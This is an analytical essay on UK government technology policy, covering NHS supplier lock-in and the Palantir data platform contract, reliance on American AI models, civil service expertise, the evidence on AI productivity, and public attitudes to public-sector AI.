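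Suppose that leaving a supplier would cost a group of hospitals £30m and that the next contract lasts three years. The current supplier can charge up to £10m a year more than an equally good rival before it becomes worthwhile to leave. If common standards reduce the cost of leaving to £6m, the most it can overcharge falls to £2m a year, which benefits the hospitals even if they never switch.

Open standards alone wouldn't reduce the cost that far. They let a hospital take its data away, but staff would still have to learn new screens, and engineers would have to rebuild the reports and automated tasks they had set up in the old supplier's software. A new AI model may also respond differently to the same instructions, so the hospital would have to test everything again. A serious version of the rule would require suppliers to document what they build and to rehearse a handover. That would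 raise bidders' costs, and the government might lose a good product because its maker refused the terms.

Gurumurthy told Durran that when governments link data badly, they create a platform that gives one company too much power and lock-in. He said this leads to a public backlash, and gave the example of GPs who "don't want to play ball with Palantir", the American data company. He said it also lets the dominant company keep the benefits for itself and shut out competitors, where a richer market might have grown.

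Palantir runs the NHS Federated Data Platform, which connects patient and hospital records held by different trusts. The contract dates from 2023 and could earn the company up to £330m over seven years, as Stan (2026) reports in *UK to end Palantir's NHS contract in 2029, not now*. In a hearing published by UK Parliament, an MP put it to Palantir executive Louis Mosley that the company had entered the NHS during Covid by offering to help manage data for a token £1. Mosley strongly denied that the company had bought its way in. A very cheap first contract is nevertheless a well-known way to make later ones hard for rivals to win.

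The backlash goes beyond GPs. The British Medical Association has asked doctors to limit their engagement with the platform, according to a campaign letter in Foxglove's *New Health Secretary Yvette Cooper*. Kidron said that the Leeds and Manchester hospital trusts consider it worse than the systems they had built themselves. The government replies that Palantir works only on NHS England's instructions and neither owns nor controls the data. In March 2026 the health minister Baroness Merron credited the platform with nearly 100,000 extra operations, in a debate reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *NHS* (2026). Marsden (2026) reports in *Palantir's controversial NHS contract* that MPs and medics dispute the platform's value.

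On 16 November the health minister James Frith told MPs that the contract would end in 2029. The government could have used a break clause in early 2027 but chose a two-year extension, which Frith called "a bridge, not the destination". A new tender will focus on open standards and working across systems. Frith said the NHS should avoid "being locked into any single technology". This is very close to Gurumurthy's rule, though there is no sign that the essay influenced the decision. Foreign firms may bid, but Frith did not say whether Palantir could.

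The timetable for changing supplier is tight, as the contract ends in March 2029, according to Good Law Project's *WIN* (2026). Formal procurement will start in the second half of 2027 and should take 18 months. Even if it starts on 1 July, that leaves about three months to move the hospitals to a new supplier. If it starts after September, the contract will end before procurement does. A ministerial answer on Parallel Parliament confirms that the government expects every NHS provider and local care board in England to be using the platform by 2028/29, so the cost of leaving will be near its highest just as the contract ends. The platform also includes AI tools, as a written answer published in August 2026 confirmed (UK Parliament, 2026), and hospitals that come to rely on these tools will have more to rebuild.

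Foxglove, a campaign group, argues that the extension was unnecessary because the contract already obliges Palantir to provide up to 24 months of support after termination (EuropeanPowell, 2026, *One end date is not an exit*). If the contract does require this, the NHS had a right to leave but still didn't feel able to use it. That suggests Gurumurthy's rule would need an alternative supplier, or an NHS team ready to take over, as well as the right clauses.

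The Commons science and technology committee has instead called for British companies to get priority for big NHS contracts, according to Digital Health's *MPs call for NHS to rely on UK tech firms* (2025). This might keep more of the money and skills in Britain, but a British supplier with a closed system could lock the NHS in just as firmly as a foreign one. Gurumurthy's rule deals with lock-in more directly because it applies to suppliers of any nationality.

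### Dependence on American AI models

A supplier's nationality matters more when the risk comes from a foreign government. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic, the American maker of the Claude models, to withdraw its two most advanced models. Anthropic restored them on 1 July (Lawfare, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, October). A British hospital or ministry that had built a service on either model would have needed a substitute for 19 days, and no clause in its contract could have prevented the withdrawal.

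Gurumurthy and Jonathan Black discussed this dependence, a strategic bet on Europe and coalitions of middle powers, according to My Podcast Data's episode notes. Gurumurthy's own framing is clearer in his conversation with Durran, where he described a range from controlling a technology yourself, to depending on people you trust, to accepting that adversaries own it. He asked her which layers, from energy and minerals up to AI models, were both important and realistic to control.

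Durran's answer was to concentrate on data and standards. She sees no credible British or European alternative to Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services, and said that Nesta can't use the most advanced AI models while keeping the data in the UK, because the country lacks the computing power. Gurumurthy raised with her the criticism that Britain's investments in its own AI are "tiny and we're late". She agreed, but thought it would be silly not to try.

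Full independence would be expensive, which supports her choice of priorities. Reed reports on the Effective Altruism Forum that Anton Leicht, a Carnegie fellow, estimates that a group of allied democracies would need about $500 billion over four years to build their own frontier models, and thinks it probably won't happen. A guest on the Council on Foreign Relations' *The AI Trilemma* called total independence a "pipe dream" for Europe. He advised Europeans to build on the parts of the supply chain where they are already strong, such as the British chip designer Arm.

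Common standards would still leave Britain dependent on American models but would make an interruption in access less damaging. A hospital that keeps its records in an open format and has already tested a second model could switch within days. If both models are American, the US government could cut off access to both with a single order, so the backup for essential services should be a model that the NHS can run on its own computers. This model might be noticeably worse than the best American one, and the NHS would have to pay to maintain and test it even in years when it wasn't needed.

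## Skills, judgement and proof of benefit inside government

Maintaining a backup model takes engineers, and a government that outsources most of its technical work may not have them. Gurumurthy ends his Prospect essay with a broader worry that the British state "has come to see itself as a contracting authority" instead of an institution with competence of its own.

### Buying without expertise

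In procurement law, a "contracting authority" is a public body that buys goods or services. Gurumurthy seems to mean that officials now think of buying as the state's main job. He says Britain has lost some of the capacity it once had and never built the rest, such as long-term investors in the pension system and people in the Treasury who can underwrite industrial bets. Both examples are about finance, and he asserts that the state has lost competence without giving evidence of how much.

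Mallory Durran made a better case for it, at least for technology. In Nesta's *How Andy Burnham can build a sovereign digital state*, she told Gurumurthy that in most of the public sector the person with the final say on a digital purchase isn't an experienced engineer. Suppliers add extras, and the buyer can't tell which are worth having. She called talent "a national emergency". This is one insider's account, but she spent ten years working on government technology. She also accepted that putting an engineer in every team wouldn't be sensible. Common standards would partly make up for the missing expertise, because a buyer could insist on them without understanding every detail of the product.

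A council with no technical staff that was choosing an AI note-taking tool for its social workers would have to rely on the supplier's demonstration and figure for time saved. Two engineers could test the tool on recordings of local accents, count how often it gets the name of a medicine wrong, and find out what it would cost to move the notes elsewhere. Sharing a team between councils is more realistic than each hiring its own, because England has more than 300 councils, and three engineers each would mean hiring over 900 in competition with AI companies that pay far more.

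Earlier in the essay, Gurumurthy mentions the AI Security Institute, a counterexample to his closing complaint, but he doesn't connect the two. The institute shows that the government can recruit strong technical staff for a new body with a narrow job. It would help the council only indirectly, because testing advanced models is different from checking whether a tool writes accurate notes about a family in Rochdale. The institute has published Inspect, free software for evaluating models, but the council would need somebody who could use it.

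The Number 10 Data Science team may be a better model for councils. In a conference talk, Eoin Mulgrew said the team was recruiting engineers from outside government through a fellowship and building a group of "forward-deployed" engineers, who work alongside the people who will use what they build. A council with a social care backlog could use one of these engineers for six months more easily than it could use a research institute.

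Ordinary staff need some knowledge too. On Nesta's podcast about public-sector AI, James Kuht said he still often meets civil servants who avoid Microsoft's Copilot because they think Microsoft will train its models on what they type. He said the version their departments use is as secure as Word in the cloud, and that people change their minds as soon as they learn this. Kuht sells AI training, so he has a reason to see lack of training as the obstacle. *Adopt, Innovate, Transform*, a Fabian Society report (Otto and Donaghy, 2026), used a survey of 2,067 members of the FDA, a civil servants' union. Dave Penman, the union's general secretary, said in the Fabian Society press release that members had a "strong appetite" for AI but that its introduction was inconsistent across departments. The union supported the project, and members who answer a survey about AI may be keener on it than their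 colleagues.

### One civil service for central and local government

Gurumurthy told Hashemi that Britain should have a single civil service covering central and local government, and that officials should have to work in both to get promoted. He called this the "single most beneficial thing" for policymaking in Whitehall, because officials would understand the constraints on the people who carry out their policies. He thinks it would also help councils, but said it would be "really hard to do". His own career probably explains some of his enthusiasm, since he found central government powerful but remote from practice, and local work practical but limited.

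He didn't mention AI in this part of the interview, but a common employer could affect the council and its note-taking tool. The official who writes national guidance on AI notes might have spent two years in a social care department. She would know that social workers often write up one visit in the car before the next, and that if a rule required them to check every line, they would either ignore it or lose the time the tool had saved. A common employer could also lend the council an engineer without changing the engineer's contract or pension.

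There are two difficulties, apart from the administrative work of merging pay and pensions. Council officers answer to elected councillors, but a manager who needs Whitehall's approval for promotion may listen less to those councillors. Compulsory moves also suit generalists better than engineers. Durran said that judging a data system takes training and experience of building such systems on a large scale, which somebody who has to change jobs every two years may never acquire. Secondments and a separate promotion route for specialists would bring much of the benefit with less disruption.

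The proposal might attract more interest now than when Gurumurthy made it. Stanley notes in *Civil Service Reform 29* that Burnham's chancellor, John Healey, once co-chaired GovernUp, a programme on reforming Whitehall. That role does not commit Healey to merging two workforces.

### The conversation with Geoff Mulgan

Gurumurthy's conversation with Mulgan in September 2026 was mainly about how officials should use AI in their own work. According to Nesta's notes, which don't separate the two men's views, they discussed how civil servants could use AI to analyse evidence, test ideas and model scenarios quickly, and why it is critical to avoid depending on it and to keep human judgement intact.

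The two men spent about three and a half minutes on the spending review, in which the Treasury sets departments' budgets for several years. The notes don't record what either man proposed, but an AI model could, for example, check whether two departments had both claimed the same saving. They spent four minutes on whether AI could make state planning work, three on improving meetings and two on "smarter regulators".

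A shorter chapter is about whether AI will "create overconfident generalists". This is a real risk in a civil service that moves people between subjects. An official new to the water industry can now produce a fluent briefing on company debt in an hour. If the model has mixed up gross and net debt, the official may not notice, and the minister has no reason to suspect it. Before AI, the official would probably have had to ask a specialist. Kuht described civil servants as suddenly having PhD-level intelligence in almost every subject "that occasionally lies". As models improve, errors will become rarer, but officials will also have less practice at catching them.

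There is little evidence on whether AI improves this kind of work. Joseph Rowntree Foundation's *Harder, better, faster, stronger* found very little on complex or contested policymaking tasks, and no systematic record of where the public sector was using AI tools or whether they improved results. Drawing on Policy Atlas, their own project on AI in policymaking, Nesta staff argue that government can't make full use of AI until it has fixed the foundations, which is close to what Gurumurthy says about data and state capacity.

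The two men also spent about a minute and a half on how many civil servants there should be. In *Rachel Reeves' spending review aims for a smaller, more efficient civil service*, Worlidge put the number in 2025 at 516,455 full-time equivalents and noted that it had grown again. *A roadmap for AI*, an earlier Nesta blog post, was "pretty sceptical" that AI would decimate the number of public employees. Models have improved enormously since then, so the post is not a reliable guide to either man's present view.

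Another short chapter concerns a democratic alternative to centralised, authoritarian uses of AI, but the notes don't explain what it would be. Gurumurthy had discussed related questions in early 2022, months before ChatGPT came out, when he interviewed William Isaac, a DeepMind researcher on the fairness and governance of AI. The programme notes for Nesta's *The Mission* list facial recognition, Instagram and algorithmic bias in criminal justice as topics, but give no conclusions. Such bias can arise because police records partly reflect where officers choose to patrol. Police who use a model trained on those records may send more officers to the same streets, where they make more arrests and so appear to confirm the prediction. The interview shows that Gurumurthy's interest in AI has included its use by the state against citizens, though his later essay deals much more with the power of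 companies.

### When saved time raises productivity

Whether government needs fewer officials depends on what happens to the time that AI saves. Imagine a team that handles 1,000 benefit cases a week. A new tool saves 10% of staff time and adds 3% to the team's total costs. If the staff put all the saved time into more cases of the same quality, output rises to 1,000 / 0.9 ≈ 1,111 a week. Productivity, here output per pound spent, changes by a factor of:

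1.111 / 1.03 ≈ 1.079

That is a rise of about 8%. But if every case then goes to a panel that can approve only 1,000 a week, the factor is:

1.000 / 1.03 ≈ 0.971

Productivity falls by about 3%, although the tool works as well as before. The staff may be less rushed, which has some value, but the public pays more without getting more decisions.

The team breaks even at 1,030 cases, which means turning only about 27% of the saved time into extra cases. That fairly low threshold is a good argument for trying cheap tools. But if the team completes 1,111 cases and mistakes make each one worth 5% less, the gain shrinks from 8% to about 2.5%.

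The team could also gain with the panel still in place by moving some staff elsewhere. If salaries make up 80% of its costs and it moves a tenth of its staff, total costs fall by 5% even after paying for the tool, and productivity rises by about 5%. In practice, a team can't always release a tenth of its people, especially when the tool saves each of them 20 minutes here and there, so a manager has to redesign the jobs first.

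### Results from AI Exemplars and Extract

The AI Exemplars were government projects begun in 2025 to find out where AI was useful and what stopped it spreading. *What we learned from the Prime Minister's AI Exemplars programme* (Government Digital Service, 2026), the main public account of the results, reports that AI tools in probation had summarised more than 150,000 meetings, and that the NHS AI Diagnostic Fund had supported millions of scans and helped reduce waiting times for results.

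The probation figure shows that staff use the tools, but not that probation works better. If each summary saved 20 minutes, which is only a guess, the total would be 50,000 hours, or the work of roughly 30 full-time staff for a year. To judge productivity, an evaluator would also need to know what officers did with those hours, how many summaries they had to correct and what the tools cost. The account doesn't compare these teams with similar ones that didn't have the tools.

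It acknowledges that moving beyond pilots was slow and took a lot of resources. Teams struggled to show early value, buy what they needed and make data usable, and several departments were doing similar work at the same time. The Government Digital Service therefore planned to concentrate on a smaller number of large projects, including a national AI tutoring programme.

These findings support much of what Gurumurthy says about data and contracts, because the same obstacles held up many unrelated projects. They fit less well with his picture of services that constantly run small tests, because the government ran a portfolio of small tests and decided that too few of them led to anything further. He could answer that the government should fix the obstacles and keep testing, and it does intend to tackle the shared ones. But a few large national projects could leave out a council whose problem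 isn't on the list, and ministers would find a failing national project much harder to abandon than a small test. The review dates from June, a month before Burnham took office, so the plan may change.

Extract, the tool for digitising planning documents, fits Gurumurthy's ideas better. The housing ministry developed it with the Incubator for AI, a technical team inside government. Durran, who led the incubator, said on Nesta's podcast that officers sometimes have to search paper records in basements to find the restrictions on a piece of land. She mentioned notes from 1843 about endangered newts, and said that digitising the records by hand would take 50 years of work. Extract turns them into standard, open data that councils and private software companies can both use. The state's own engineers therefore built a common layer that firms can compete to build on, as Gurumurthy recommends for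 health and banking.

The project was also risky. Durran said the team didn't know at the start whether the software could read enough kinds of document accurately, and she praised ministers and senior officials for paying to find out. A department that only bought finished products would have had to wait for a supplier to take that risk.

No published trial appears to compare planning decisions in councils with and without Extract, so its effect on planning is still unclear. Accuracy matters more once the records are open, because a wrongly drawn boundary could spread from one council's files into every product that uses the data.

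### The Ada Lovelace Institute's criticism

In May 2026, the Ada Lovelace Institute, an independent research body, published a briefing on claims about AI and public-sector productivity. The institute warned that a single estimate can help justify spending billions and affect workforce plans for thousands of civil servants, as Markson (2026) reports in *Public sector AI productivity claims 'require more robust evidence'*. The institute's Imogen Parker (2026) notes in *Measuring up* that government estimates of possible savings and productivity benefits run as high as £45bn a year.

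Sumedha Deshmukh and Matt Davies reviewed existing studies for the briefing. They found that most studies measured time or cost savings without checking whether services had improved, and that few counted the cost of a tool over its whole life. Researchers rarely returned after a pilot to see whether the benefits had lasted, and AI companies influenced much of the research.

Some of the studies relied on people's own estimates of the time they had saved, and some of these gave them no way to report that a task had taken longer. Parker notes that people are very poor at reporting how they use their time. If staff in the benefits team report a 10% time saving but have really saved 2%, the tool lowers productivity by about 1%, even when no later step delays them. A manager who trusted the survey would think productivity had risen by 8%.

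Parker's example from social work shows why even an accurate measure of time saved can mislead. Social workers in the institute's small study thought AI transcription could give them more time with families, while some managers suggested they might raise caseloads instead. Higher caseloads could still raise productivity, but if the pressure caused more social workers to leave or make mistakes, the gain could disappear, perhaps long after a pilot had ended.

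Diane Coyle, a Cambridge economist, cites a more impressive result: one council's claim that AI saved 44% of administrative time in adult social care and let it start to reduce a backlog. That would free 22% of a social worker's week if administration takes up half of it, but under 9% if administration takes up a fifth. The shrinking backlog is better evidence of benefit than either figure, because it suggests that some of the saved time went to people waiting for care. But the backlog reduction is also the council's own claim, and Coyle warns that spreading such results across the public sector will be hard.

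The briefing describes the evidence that AI raises productivity as mixed and the methods as weak. This doesn't show that AI fails to raise productivity, and some benefits may be going unmeasured. Gurumurthy could easily accept the briefing's recommendations, which include reporting ranges and tracking errors and service quality, because he wants rigorous tests before a service spreads a new practice. But the recommendations count against treating large national savings as money that ministers can already plan to spend.

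### What the public thinks

In the Nesta poll, which Opinium conducted with 2,050 UK adults in November 2025, 41% saw public-sector AI as dangerous or unproven, 29% saw it as transformative, and 30% chose neither. Nesta's *Five essential insights for public sector managers on AI and public trust* gives the wording of the first option, that AI is "dangerous and/or unproven technology" and the public sector shouldn't use it. This combines two different opinions, since somebody who thinks a tool is unproven may be happy to see a trial.

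More people in the poll supported than opposed AI in the NHS (38% to 31%) and in education (36% to 30%). Opponents outnumbered supporters in policing and criminal justice (38% to 28%) and in social care (34% to 29%). So Gurumurthy's two main examples, health records and teaching, are in areas where opinion is more favourable, though neither area has majority support. The poll also had no questions about recording lessons or sharing genetic data, which might be less popular.

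Trust in government use of AI is low, but it isn't clear how low. Nesta's guide for managers says 23% agree that public bodies will use AI responsibly, while its press release on the survey gives 40% and doesn't explain the difference. A separate Ipsos poll for Deloitte and the think tank Re:State found that more people saw risks than benefits, according to Computing's *Britons fear AI could erode 'human touch' in public services, poll suggests*.

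Nesta's *How does the public feel about AI analysing UK government consultation responses?* reports on 18 sessions in which 144 people learned about Consult, a government tool that sorts responses to public consultations into themes. By the end, 60% felt positive about it and 18% negative, but only 45% thought the benefits outweighed the risks. When asked to choose up to three safeguards, 85% included human oversight. Many groups were uneasy that Consult used a model from OpenAI, an American company, which suggests that people who aren't policy experts share Gurumurthy's concern with digital sovereignty.

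Magic Notes, a note-taking tool for social workers, did better. Nesta held 18 workshops of about three and a half hours with 137 people, and 74% ended up thinking its benefits outweighed the risks, even though the national poll found more opposition than support for AI in social care. Only 13% had been satisfied with the existing social care process, so participants may have thought there was little to lose.

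Peach, who directs this work at Nesta, concludes that context can turn fear of AI into more pragmatic criticism. The sessions are consistent with that, but they don't isolate the effect of information. In the Consult sessions, people rated the risks of AI in general first and those of Consult later. Their concern may have fallen because of what they learned, or because sorting consultation responses is a fairly mild use of AI. No comparison group discussed the tool without the briefing. Nesta also offers these assessments to other public bodies, so it has an interest in showing that they build confidence. The workshops last three hours, so no government could run them for every voter.

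The poll is harder to reconcile with the pace Gurumurthy wants. By 52% to 20%, people preferred that the government consult the public before introducing AI rather than leave the decision to experts, and by 46% to 18% they thought public support mattered more than money in judging a tool. In his essay, Gurumurthy proposes a health-data scheme and a rule for contracts but doesn't say how the public would help design either. The Consult sessions suggest that people would ask practical questions if they were involved. Participants wanted to know what the tool would cost to maintain and whether the time it saved would be used for more consultation or lead to fewer jobs. A department that had measured only the minutes saved couldn't answer those questions.
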